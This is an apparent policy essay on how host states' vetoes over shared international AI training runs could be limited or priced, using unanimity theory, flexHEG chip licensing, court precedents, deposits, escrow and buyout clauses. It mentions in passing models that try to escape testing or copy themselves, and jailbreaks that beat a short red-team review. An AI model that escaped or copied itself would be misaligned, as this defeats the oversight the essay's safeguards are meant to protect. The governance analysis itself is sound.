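The order is evidence of a home state's power over finished models, not of a host's power to halt a run. It matters to hosts mainly because Washington might use the same power to retaliate. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, is a collaboration between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI, so if the UAE halted an American company's run, it could put its own services at risk.

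### Has a host ever threatened an AI training run?

There is no documented case of a host state threatening to halt an AI training run to win a concession. Two events come closest. In June, the United States restricted a US company's finished models, but did not halt a training run. In March, Iran damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, but it was an outside attacker, and the two host governments gained no bargaining power from the damage.

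The lack of cases is weak evidence of how hosts would behave, because few have had the opportunity. Frontier developers have most of their computing power at home, and the large Gulf sites are not yet known to have been used for training. Hosts might also have made private demands that went unreported, such as asking for cheaper access to a model when a contract came up for renewal.

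## Should a host's veto be limited, and how?

The founders of a shared training run could decide in advance how strong to make each host's veto, its power to halt the run. Weakening the veto is not obviously right, because a host that could use it to extort its partners could also use it to protect itself if they wanted to do something dangerous.

### The case for a strong veto

Aarne and Petrie discuss keeping the veto instead of designing the system to remove it. If every major party can stop AI development, it continues only while all of them consent. They note that requiring this consent could be justified for a technology that might threaten all of humanity.

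Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, made the general argument for unanimity using the example of an oil pool shared by many drillers. Each driller's pumping harms the others, so they might all gain from a common limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may give a driller with unusually modern equipment a quota that benefits the others at that driller's expense, so the vote harms the driller as its neighbours' pumping did. If every driller has to agree, one that would lose can refuse until the others compensate it. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

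Members of a shared run have more reason than the drillers to insist on consenting beforehand. The drillers could repay a neighbour for a bad quota, but nobody could compensate the victims of the worst accidents that supporters of shared runs fear.

A veto may also be the only leverage a weaker state has. If a small host with no frontier developer asks for an extra safety test, or for cheap access to the finished model, its partners can ignore it unless it can stop the run. Strong states also have reason to want a veto. Aarne and Petrie point out that under majority voting, the other members could pass a rule that slows the type of chip one state mainly uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. They expect major states to demand a veto for this reason, so a shared run without vetoes might never attract the members it needs.

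But requiring consent protects only those whose consent is required. In Aarne and Petrie's design, a few major states or blocs would hold the vetoes, smaller states might have to share one, and most of the people exposed to the risk would have no say.

A veto protects cautious states only if disagreement stops the run. If the run continues under its current rules until every member agrees to stricter ones, the veto helps the member most willing to take risks, because that member can block the change. The default when members disagree may therefore matter more than which members hold vetoes.

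### What unanimity costs

In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explained why they would not require unanimity in practice. If a group cannot act without a member's consent, that consent is worth the whole gain from agreement, so each member has a reason to hide how much it wants the deal. A member of a group of two knows that refusing sacrifices its own gain, but in a larger group the deal may fail anyway because someone else refuses, so each member is slower to make concessions. They expected the time and effort needed to reach agreement to rise with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate.

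Requiring slightly less than unanimous consent can greatly reduce hold-up. In some towns, the owners of nearby property can block an exemption from the zoning rules if 20% of them object. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn could hold out for the entire value of the exemption. Under the 20% rule, a stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation, because too few neighbours may join the protest. If Forethought's proposal required consent from 80% of its nine founders, eight would have to sign, so two would have to refuse together to block an agreement.

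The same rule would silence a single founder that was right about a danger. Sastry and colleagues warned that every veto holder could gain enormous power, and also noted that well-intentioned vetoes have sometimes blocked progress towards the goals they were meant to serve. A host could do this in a shared run by refusing to approve a better safety monitor until its partners paid it.

### Where fair bargaining ends

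A state may reasonably ask for something in return for hosting part of a run, so a rule against extortion needs a way to tell extortion from compensation. Buchanan and Tullock defined compensation as whatever payment secures agreement, which does not separate the two. If a factory's smoke does more harm than a filter costs, everyone gains when the residents pay for the filter, but partners who pay an extortionist also prefer the deal to no deal.

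One possible standard for a fair demand is what the host could have obtained before anyone spent money. In the earlier example of a $60bn model, an even split gave a single host $10bn if the parties bargained at the start, but $25bn once the partners had spent $30bn. By this standard, the first $10bn is fair bargaining and the other $15bn is hold-up. A host could still ask for more if its costs had risen, for instance if the run used twice as much electricity as its partners had promised.

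Who would benefit from the demand also matters. Testing of the model by outside experts would protect the other members as much as the host that insisted on it, whereas lower steel tariffs would benefit only the host. A demand for a share of the model's benefits is harder to classify, since it concerns the run but enriches the host. Members could settle those shares before they build anything and reserve the veto for safety, but a small state has the least leverage at that stage, so this arrangement would favour states that could build a model without the small state's help.

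### When every chip's permission expires

The flexHEG chips described earlier would give each designated state a veto, because their rules would expire unless all those states signed a new version. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call the secure processor that enforces these rules a guarantee processor. It could, for example, block large training runs unless the model passed certain safety checks. If someone tried to open the enclosure around it and the AI chip, the device would erase its secret keys, and some versions would also destroy the chip.

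Suppose the states sign a three-month version that runs from 1 January to 1 April. If one state refuses to sign its replacement, all the chips in every member country lock on 1 April. Each state would have four chances a year to do this, even if it had no data centre of its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix faults quickly, which would raise the number of chances to 12 a year.

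A 100-day run would last longer than a three-month version, so the partners would need at least one new set of signatures after they had begun spending money. The states could instead sign a 130-day version before the run began. Most of the bargaining would then happen while the partners could still walk away, but nobody could force the chips' owners to install an urgent correction during the run.

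*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run. Its open questions include what should happen when one of those parties does not respond.

### Extending the old rules

Aarne and Petrie's main answer to such a refusal is to let some of the states extend the current rules. The table shows the choices if three states hold signing keys.

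| Signatures needed to extend | States that must refuse to lock the chips | States needed to keep the old rules in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

As with key shares, protecting against refusal weakens protection against collusion. Under a one-signature rule, a state could publicly sign stricter rules and then secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones, and those chips could not detect that newer rules existed.

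Keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor might prevent this. The processor would number or date everything it signs and refuse to sign two versions that would be in force at once. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Under a two-signature rule, two states could still threaten to lock the chips unless the third made concessions. Their own chips would lock too, so the threat would be most believable if they had fewer chips or were further behind in AI. With nine signatories and a majority rule, five would have to refuse to sign. More signatories would make such a coalition harder to form, but would also slow down new rules and make it more likely that at least one would oppose any given safety measure.

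Majority extension also weakens a sincere safety halt. If one state refuses to sign because it has discovered that the current rules permit something dangerous, the others can extend those rules and continue, just as they could if that state were holding out for money.

The states could let a majority adopt new rules as well, but the majority could then write rules that harmed one member. Aarne and Petrie consider fixing limits on future rules in advance, but doubt that anyone could define an unfair rule precisely enough for a chip to detect it. The states could more easily allow only changes that made the rules more permissive, by making updates optional. That would protect owners from abusive restrictions, but the states could not tighten the rules after discovering a new danger or force anyone to repair a security flaw.

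### A restricted mode instead of a complete stop

The states could also make expiry less damaging. In Aarne and Petrie's version, a chip with expired rules would fall back to a basic set of permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. It could still run any program as part of a small cluster with slow outside connections. It could also do work that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running finished models they had found safe. A refusal to sign would therefore stop the training of new frontier models without cutting off the businesses and public services that used existing ones.

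Letting partners run finished models during a dispute would reduce what a host could demand. Based on the earlier estimate of data-centre revenue, partners with a gigawatt of chips in the run and enough customers could earn up to about $2bn a month this way. They would lose less by waiting, so they would pay less to end the dispute. Buchanan and Tullock saw reducing the amount at stake as the only way to make hard bargaining less profitable.

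The fallback would also help a host that stopped training over a real safety concern, because the host would face less pressure to approve a restart if hospitals and companies still had their AI services. But it would not deter a host that was stalling, since that host would still get the delay it wanted and might lose less from it.

The permission for small clusters could become a loophole. Training methods that synchronise rarely can already combine distant sites over slow connections, so a state might link many permitted clusters into a large run. Aarne and Petrie think a fallback that permits small clusters would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. They also doubt that major states would accept being kept out of frontier research indefinitely.

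*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a simpler scheme, from the research organisation RAND, that would cut a chip's performance to 1% when its licence expired. For a data centre, that is nearly as bad as a complete stop, so the scheme would do little to lower the stakes.

### Vetoes for safety reasons only

The hosts could keep their vetoes but agree to use them only for listed safety reasons, such as evidence that the model has tried to escape its test environment or can help people make biological weapons. Halting the run over steel tariffs or profit shares would then be a clear breach. But a host could still make up a safety concern, and an honest host might find a danger that nobody had thought to list. A broader definition could cover that danger but would leave more room for pretexts.

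Greece once accepted a limit of this kind on its veto. It objected to its northern neighbour's use of the name Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to oppose the country's membership of international organisations unless the country was to be referred to there by a name other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In April 2008, NATO declined to invite the country to join until the two sides settled the name dispute.

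The country sued Greece that November and won in December 2011, according to the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011). The judges found that Greece had broken its promise by objecting. They relied on letters and statements in which Greece had made settling the dispute the "decisive criterion" for membership. The vote was 15 to one, International Law Observer reported.

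Macedonia's victory at the International Court of Justice did not get it into NATO, and it had not asked the court to reverse the alliance's decision. It joined in March 2020, after agreeing to become North Macedonia, so Greece got the name change despite losing the case. The ruling came 44 months after the NATO summit, which would be far too late for a training run that lasts 100 days. A host could also learn from the case to reveal less in its letters.

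National courts might act faster. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could write protections against abuse into their own laws or constitutions. This would be most useful in countries whose governments obey their courts, as Poland's did when its courts protected Gazprom from higher transit fees.

### A ban on unrelated demands

Members could also forbid one another to link a halt to unrelated issues. This has a precedent at the United Nations. In 1947 the Soviet Union argued that five former enemy states, including Italy and Hungary, should join the organisation together. Other members wanted to consider each application separately, and the General Assembly asked for legal advice.

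In the International Court of Justice's *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the judges decided by nine votes to six that a member could not add its own conditions for admission to those in the UN Charter. That ruled out making one country's admission depend on another's. But the judges also held that a member's reasons for its vote were "subject to no control". A government could therefore comply by voting no without stating its demand.

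The opinion was not binding, and the Soviet Union continued to veto applicants. The deadlock ended only in December 1955, when the members made the kind of bargain that the judges had rejected. They linked the applications of 16 countries, including all five former enemies, and admitted them on the same day.

In a shared run, such a ban would make open extortion more embarrassing and give the partners a respectable reason to refuse. It would not stop private hints, or a host that wanted only delay. It should do little harm to a sincere safety halt as long as the host could still ask for remedies related to the danger, such as money for more testing. However, a strict ban could also prevent a useful compromise by forbidding the partners from offering a frightened host something unrelated to the run.

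### Halts that end automatically

A time limit addresses the risk that a host will prolong a halt by asking for one more test. For example, a rule could let any host stop the whole run for 14 days without proving anything, with the halt ending after that unless someone else agrees to renew it.

Limiting a halt to 14 days would reduce the threat but not remove it. In the earlier example of stalling, the host would still gain about $0.4bn net from a 14-day halt, so it might go ahead with one. But the other members would lose about $1.3bn, rather than the $2.85bn they lost from a month's delay, so they would pay less to prevent it.

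A host could start another halt as soon as the first ended, so the rule would have to limit repeats. Even with only one halt each, four hosts could together delay a 100-day run by 56 days. Requiring a second state to approve a renewal would stop a lone host from stalling, but might not stop one with a close ally among the members.

A time limit on the halt is dangerous if the investigation takes longer than the limit allows. Partners that wanted to continue the run could wait for the halt to end, and might withhold cooperation with the investigation until then. The host could also ignore the deadline, because even if a treaty ends its legal right to stop the run, someone in that country still has to reconnect the power.

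### Independent technical review

Members could ask outside experts to decide whether a halt should continue. The experts could examine a saved checkpoint while training was stopped, and could work much faster than a court if the members appointed them before the run began.

Experts reviewing a veto would need clear questions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that governments may not accept an expert council's overall judgement of AI risk, because they may weigh the dangers differently or accept different levels of risk. Governments can agree more easily on narrower questions, such as whether the model really tried to copy itself and whether it does so again under the same conditions. But narrow questions can miss a danger that nobody has learned to test for.

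Short reviews can also give false reassurance. The same paper describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful output, but no single tester succeeded in all ten test cases. Within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public, several people had found methods that worked in all ten. A review team with two weeks might clear an unsafe model.

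Suppose, extending the earlier example of false alarms, that a host raises one real alarm and about four false ones over 20 months, and that each halt costs the partners $3bn. Suppose also that reviewers confirm 90% of real alarms and reject 80% of false ones. They would spare the partners about three needless halts, worth about $9bn, but there would be a 10% chance that they cleared a real danger. Even if the review took no time, it would be worth having only if that danger would cost less than roughly $90bn. Partners who fear something worse should tell the reviewers to keep the run stopped unless there is strong evidence that it is safe, and accept that more false alarms will be upheld. Review would be worth more if it also discouraged hosts from inventing dangers.

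Sastry and colleagues note that veto holders must know enough about a training run to judge its risks, but that some details may be commercially sensitive. A host could even call a halt to learn how its partners train their models. Independent reviewers could see the sensitive details without passing them to the host. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might eventually reduce how much the reviewers need to see.

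The members would also have to decide who chooses the reviewers and what happens if the reviewers disagree. Experts who hope to work for the run's developer might be too willing to let the run continue. If the run restarts when the panel is split, the host has to prove that there is a danger. If the run stays stopped, the partners have to prove that there is none, and a single reviewer loyal to the host could prolong the halt.

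### Leaving with the checkpoint

Buchanan and Tullock argued that people who can easily leave a community for another have less to fear from its decisions and less reason to spend time bargaining over them. Members of a shared run would be similarly protected if they could leave with a readable checkpoint and continue training elsewhere.

A right to leave with the checkpoint would undermine a sincere safety halt more than any other limit. If a host stopped the run because it found a real danger, the others could take the checkpoint and resume training without it. The host could leave too, but that would not protect it from a dangerous model in another country. The right would also legalise much of what the partners divided the run to prevent, since a member could wait until the model was nearly finished and then leave with a copy.

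A notice period would give the other members time to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months for leaving an agreement that limits AI training. It bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could react if an outsider began to catch up. But a 100-day training run would finish before the notice period ended, even if a member gave notice on the first day. The paper would not include a right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

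States can also use the right to leave as a threat. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, then suspended its withdrawal before it took effect. The next year, the United States promised to arrange two nuclear reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. The programme probably gave North Korea more leverage in those negotiations than the notice did, but the notice made the danger more urgent. A member with a large share of a run's chips might likewise threaten to leave to get better terms.

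The partners could reduce these risks by allowing exit only after reviewers had rejected a host's safety claim. Until then, each member would hold an encrypted checkpoint that it could not open alone. Suppose a host stopped the 100-day run on day 60, failed to convince the reviewers within 14 days and still refused to switch its site back on. The other three could then open the checkpoint without the host's key share and finish about 27 days late, plus restart time. An honest host would have two weeks to make its case, but if the reviewers wrongly rejected it, the dangerous run would continue in the other three countries.

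## Can a veto be given a price?

The partners could put a price on halting the run instead of restricting when a host may do it. The host would pay if it used its veto badly, or would have to let the run continue if its partners paid it a fair sum. Lawyers and economists have designed several schemes of this kind, mostly for neighbours, voters and business partners who are subject to the same courts.

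### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others can take or destroy the right without the holder's consent if they pay a sum that a court or another official body sets. If the right is inalienable, the holder can't sell it.

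If a property rule protects the host's veto, the host can name any price for letting the run continue. Under a liability rule, the partners could override the halt by paying the host an amount set by a tribunal. A liability rule could instead give the partners a right to an uninterrupted run and let the host halt it by paying for the delay.

Calabresi and Melamed argue for liability rules mainly because these rules prevent holdouts. Suppose 1,000 people each own a plot that they value at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The park is worth $10m and the land $8m, but the sale may fail because too many owners ask for more than $10,000 in the hope of getting some of the $2m difference. A liability rule lets the town take the land at an official price, but that price may be wrong. An owner who asks for $12,000 may be holding out or may be deeply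 attached to the place, and officials can't tell which.

According to Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, property rules suit cases where valuation is hard and bargaining is cheap, and liability rules suit cases where valuation is easy and bargaining is expensive. A halted run fits neither. Bargaining is expensive because the model loses value every day, and nobody has a reliable way to value a small risk of catastrophe.

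### A halt that costs $3bn

Suppose a 30-day halt would cost the other members $3bn. The host believes that continuing the run has a 1% chance of causing $1tn of harm, 5% of which would fall on the host, and that the halt would prevent this harm. The halt would then avert $10bn of expected harm, more than three times its cost. But only $0.5bn of that benefit would go to the host, so a flat charge of $3bn would lead it to let the run continue, even though the members should want the halt.

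A property rule could also lead to the wrong result. Suppose the partners would bear 20% of the harm, the host 5% and people outside the project 75%. Cancelling the halt would save the partners $3bn and expose them to $2bn of expected harm, so they would pay the host up to $1bn to cancel it. The host would accept anything above $0.5bn, its own expected harm. Both would gain from the deal, while outsiders would face $7.5bn of expected harm and receive nothing.

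Calabresi and Melamed thought costs to third parties could justify forbidding a sale, especially when nobody can measure those costs objectively. By that reasoning, the members should not be able to buy off a sincere safety halt. If a tribunal set an override price instead, the price would have to include the outsiders' $7.5bn as well as the host's $0.5bn.

The tribunal would also need to know how likely the harm was. If the true chance was 0.1% instead of 1%, the halt would avert only $1bn of expected harm and would not be worth its cost. Those two probabilities are very hard to tell apart when the event has never happened.

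### Deposits and refunds

The partners could require each host to deposit $3bn before construction began, and charge it the full deposit if it halted the run and independent reviewers found the halt unjustified. If p is the chance that the reviewers uphold the halt, the host expects to lose 3(1 − p) billion dollars. It will halt the run if this is less than the $0.5bn it gains by doing so, which requires p to be above about 83%. A $1bn reward for an upheld halt would lower the threshold to 62.5%.

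The reviewers should judge the evidence the host had when it acted. If the refund depended on the danger turning out to be real, a host that acted on a well-founded 1% risk would lose its deposit 99 times out of 100.

A deposit can deter stalling without deterring honest halts if the reviewers are accurate enough. In the earlier example, they upheld 90% of real alarms and rejected 80% of false ones. An honest host would then expect to lose $0.3bn of its $3bn deposit, less than the $0.5bn it gains from the halt. A host that stood to gain $1bn from stalling would expect to lose $2.4bn, so it would not halt the run.

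With those reviewers, any deposit between $1.25bn and $5bn would deter the stalling host without deterring the honest one. If the reviewers upheld only 70% of real alarms and rejected only 60% of false ones, the two limits would meet at about $1.67bn, and no deposit would deter only the stalling host.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, surveyed research on deposits of this kind and described similar limits. In the basic model, a deposit deters cheating if it is worth more to its owner than the gain from cheating. It can be too large only if the owner might lose it without cheating, because the owner may then refuse to post it. A state that distrusted the reviewers might refuse to join the run for the same reason.

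The members would also have to decide who gets a forfeited deposit. Raub reports that in experiments, deposits had a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensated the other side. But partners who stood to receive $3bn would have a reason to press the reviewers to reject an honest halt. Giving the money to an unrelated public fund would remove that motive, though the partners would then get nothing for their lost time.

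Charging by the day would still let a host profit from brinkmanship. At $3bn for 30 days, a one-day halt would cost $100m. The host in the earlier example gained $440m on average by switching its site off for a day, so it would still make $340m after the charge. A minimum charge above $440m for each rejected halt would remove the gain, but might deter an honest host that needed only a day to check a strange test result.

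### What escrow can and cannot do

A host that loses its case may refuse to pay. Calabresi and Melamed noted that even the owner of a cabbage patch can't keep the cabbages from a bigger neighbour unless the state steps in. No authority can step in between states in the same way. Escrow partly solves this, because a neutral bank holds the money from the start and releases it when the reviewers have decided, so nobody has to collect it from the host.

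Iran and the United States used escrow in 1981, as part of the agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. They put $1bn of Iran's frozen assets into an account in the Netherlands, and a tribunal in The Hague used it to pay American claimants who won their cases. Iran promised to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500m. The escrow let claimants collect from a hostile government, but it secured the money already in the account much better than the promise to add more. Iran let the balance stay below the minimum from late 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal found that it had not complied.

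In a shared run, one unjustified halt could use up the whole $3bn, and the host would then have no deposit to lose by halting the run again. The partners could refill the account from the host's share of the model's benefits, but they would have to agree on this before they built anything, because afterwards the host could demand something in return for its signature. Escrow can't reconnect the power or establish whether the model was dangerous, and the country where the bank is based could freeze the money in a dispute of its own.

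A fixed deposit also affects states unequally. A $3bn deposit is 0.05% of the budget for a government that spends $6tn a year, but 5% for one that spends $60bn. A rich host could treat the deposit as the price of a month's delay. If it had a 20% chance of getting away with a false alarm, it would expect to pay $2.4bn, and would go ahead if the delay was worth more than that. A rival outside the run could also cover a poorer host's deposit. The members could set deposits in proportion to national income, but a small country's deposit might then be too small to deter stalling.

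### Charging the deciding voter

Clarke (1971) proposed a way to make people reveal how much a public decision is worth to them. It is now called the pivotal mechanism because it charges only voters who change the result. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explained it with three voters choosing between options A and B. The first would pay $30 for A, the second $60 for B, and the third $40 for A, so A wins by $70 to $60.

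Each voter then pays the net loss their vote imposed on the others. Without the first voter, B would have won by $60 to $40, so the first voter pays $20. Without the third, B would have won by $60 to $30, so the third pays $30. The second voter pays nothing because their vote didn't change the result. Voters can't lower the charge by misstating their preferences, because it depends only on the others' bids. If they bid too little, they may lose a vote worth winning, and if they bid too much, they may pay more for the result than it is worth to them.

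In the $3bn example, the host would bid $0.5bn for a halt. Partners who dismissed the danger would bid $3bn against it, and the run would continue. The host could still force a halt by bidding more than $3bn, but it would then have to pay $3bn, so carrying out a threat over steel tariffs would be expensive.

The mechanism has the same flaw as the flat charge. Even if the partners believed the host, a halt would cost them $1bn more than it saved them, so they would outbid the host. The run would halt only if someone bid the outsiders' $7.5bn on their behalf. That representative would pay $0.5bn, the margin by which the run would otherwise have continued. But no institution has a mandate to bid on behalf of the rest of the world, and participants' bids would depend on their wealth as well as their fears.

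The mechanism also doesn't compensate the losers. Tideman and Tullock explain that the money it collects must be wasted or given to people who don't vote, because voters who expected a share might change their bids to increase it. This would rule out paying the $3bn to the partners who suffered the delay.

They also acknowledge that coalitions can distort the result. Suppose two hosts each bid $4bn for a halt that they value at almost nothing, and the other members bid $3bn against it. Either host's bid would be enough without the other's, so neither is decisive and both hosts pay nothing, while the other members lose $3bn. If one host backed out, the remaining host would have to pay $3bn, so the two hosts would need to trust each other, as close allies might.

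Experiments have given mixed results even without coalitions. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, found that untruthful bids were much more costly than they had expected. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that participants may bid untruthfully because they struggle to see that truthful bidding is the best strategy overall, since in any particular situation some false bid does just as well. Healy tested a version in which groups chose an amount instead of voting yes or no, and found that half of all decisions were truthful.

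Explaining the rules helps. *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof* (Masuda, Sakai and colleagues, 2019) found that the rate of truthful bidding in a related auction was 20% without advice and 47% with it. Governments could hire economists to explain the mechanism, so they might be less confused than the participants in these experiments. But governments would also have more opportunity to form coalitions, and the economists could not tell them how likely a catastrophe was.

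### Buying out the host

Many joint ventures have a clause for partners who can no longer work together. Under one such clause, the "Texas shootout", one partner names a price and the other must buy or sell at that price. A partner that names an unfairly low price risks having to sell at it. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) quotes a contract in which one partner states the value of 1% of the company and the other has 30 days to choose whether to buy or sell.

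Suppose a host owns 5% of a run and its partners own 95%. If finishing the model is worth $50bn, as in the earlier bargaining example, each 1% is worth $0.5bn. If the partners named a price of $0.3bn per 1%, the host could buy them out for $28.5bn and gain $19bn. But if it couldn't raise the money, it would have to sell its own stake, worth $2.5bn, for $1.5bn. The clause therefore protects only a host that can afford to buy. The partners might also reject it, because they divided the run to prevent any one state from taking the whole model. They could instead reserve the right to buy the host's stake at an independent valuation, which would be a form of liability rule.

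A buyout can transfer the host's equity and chips, and the partners can replace its key share, but the data centre remains under the host's laws. The buyout clause also suits a commercial dispute better than a safety halt. The party that values the model most may be the one least worried about its safety, and the danger would remain after the host sold its stake.

Companies seldom use these clauses. In a survey of American real-estate investment trusts, all 33 respondents had them in their agreements, but 82% rarely or never used them. Brooks and colleagues think this is because a partner can usually get more from an ordinary offer. If a business is worth nothing under joint ownership and $2 under a single owner, the best shootout price is $1, which divides the gain equally. A partner who instead made an ordinary offer of one cent for the other half would get almost all of the gain.

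In an experiment with 116 people, more than 90% of offers were ordinary ones when both partners knew what the business was worth. Even then, about 15% of pairs failed to reach a deal. When the partner making the offer didn't know the value and the business was worth a lot, 51% of pairs failed to reach one.

Carlsberg wanted full control of Baltic Beverages, a brewing venture in Russia that it shared with Scottish & Newcastle. It avoided a shootout, in which it would have had to name a price for the venture, by joining Heineken in a bid for Scottish & Newcastle itself. Scottish & Newcastle called this a breach of their agreement but accepted the takeover in 2008 after months of costly negotiation.

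The members of a shared run could make the clause compulsory after a long deadlock and specify who must name the price. In *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013), outcomes were unequal and inefficient when the agreement didn't specify who had that role.

A half-trained model would be especially hard to price. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, Oechssler and Roomets (2023) had 220 people divide an asset that would pay €20 or nothing, depending on a marble drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of colours. When pairs bargained freely, 32% failed to agree. A compulsory shootout and an auction always produced a single owner, but each gave the asset to the person who valued it more at most two-thirds of the time. The resulting loss was 15% to 17% of the possible gains. An imperfect compulsory procedure may therefore be better than open-ended talks, at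 least when the dispute is about money.

### Exchanging hostages

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared threats with commitments that support cooperation. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments, but a threat is one-sided, while partners make such commitments to each other to protect their relationship. They exchange "hostages", which are assets that each would lose by cheating. In a shared run, each state could install some of its own chips in another member's data centre, or keep some of its currency reserves in another member's central bank.

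Collateral has to hold its value for as long as a host could gain by stalling. Chips worth $2bn might deter a host that could gain $1bn, but if they lost half their value in a year, they would be worth no more than the gain. The members would then have to add newer chips or keep part of the collateral in cash.

The state that holds a hostage may also be tempted to keep it even when the owner has done nothing wrong. Raub's example of a hostage that avoids this problem is a house that an employee buys near a new job. The employee will lose money by leaving early, but the employer gains nothing by taking the house. The equivalent in a shared run might be a host's access to finished models on its partners' computers. Losing access could hurt the host a great deal without benefiting the partners much.

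A seizure can also provoke another. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300bn of its central bank's reserves. The war continued, and Russia later took control of several Western companies' Russian businesses, including Carlsberg's brewer Baltika. A host that lost chips abroad might likewise seize the chips its partners keep on its territory.

### Fixing each host's share before construction

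The members could also agree on each host's share of the benefits before they build anything, while everyone can still walk away. The share could include money, computing time or access to the finished model. In the $60bn example, bargaining at that stage reduced the host's payment from $25bn to $10bn.

As Hart and Moore warned, a party that can still refuse to cooperate may ask for more than its agreed share. But the share can also serve as security if the partners pay it in instalments and deduct the charge for any unjustified halt. If they paid it all at the start, they would have nothing to deduct from, and if they paid it all at the end, the host would have to trust them to pay. Regular payments from an escrow account would reduce both risks.

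A large share of the benefits can discourage a host from making an honest halt. Suppose the host is entitled to a fraction s of the benefits, and members bear the cost of delay in proportion to their shares. If a halt costs the others $3bn, it costs the host 3s/(1 − s) billion dollars. Once s exceeds one-seventh, the host would lose more from the delay than the $0.5bn it would gain by averting the danger, so it would let the run continue even if there were no charge for halting it. A host that gained $1bn from the delay would be deterred only if s exceeded one-quarter, so a share between one-seventh and one-quarter would deter the honest halt but not this one. The partners could avoid this by compensating the host for its own losses from delay whenever the reviewers upheld its halt.
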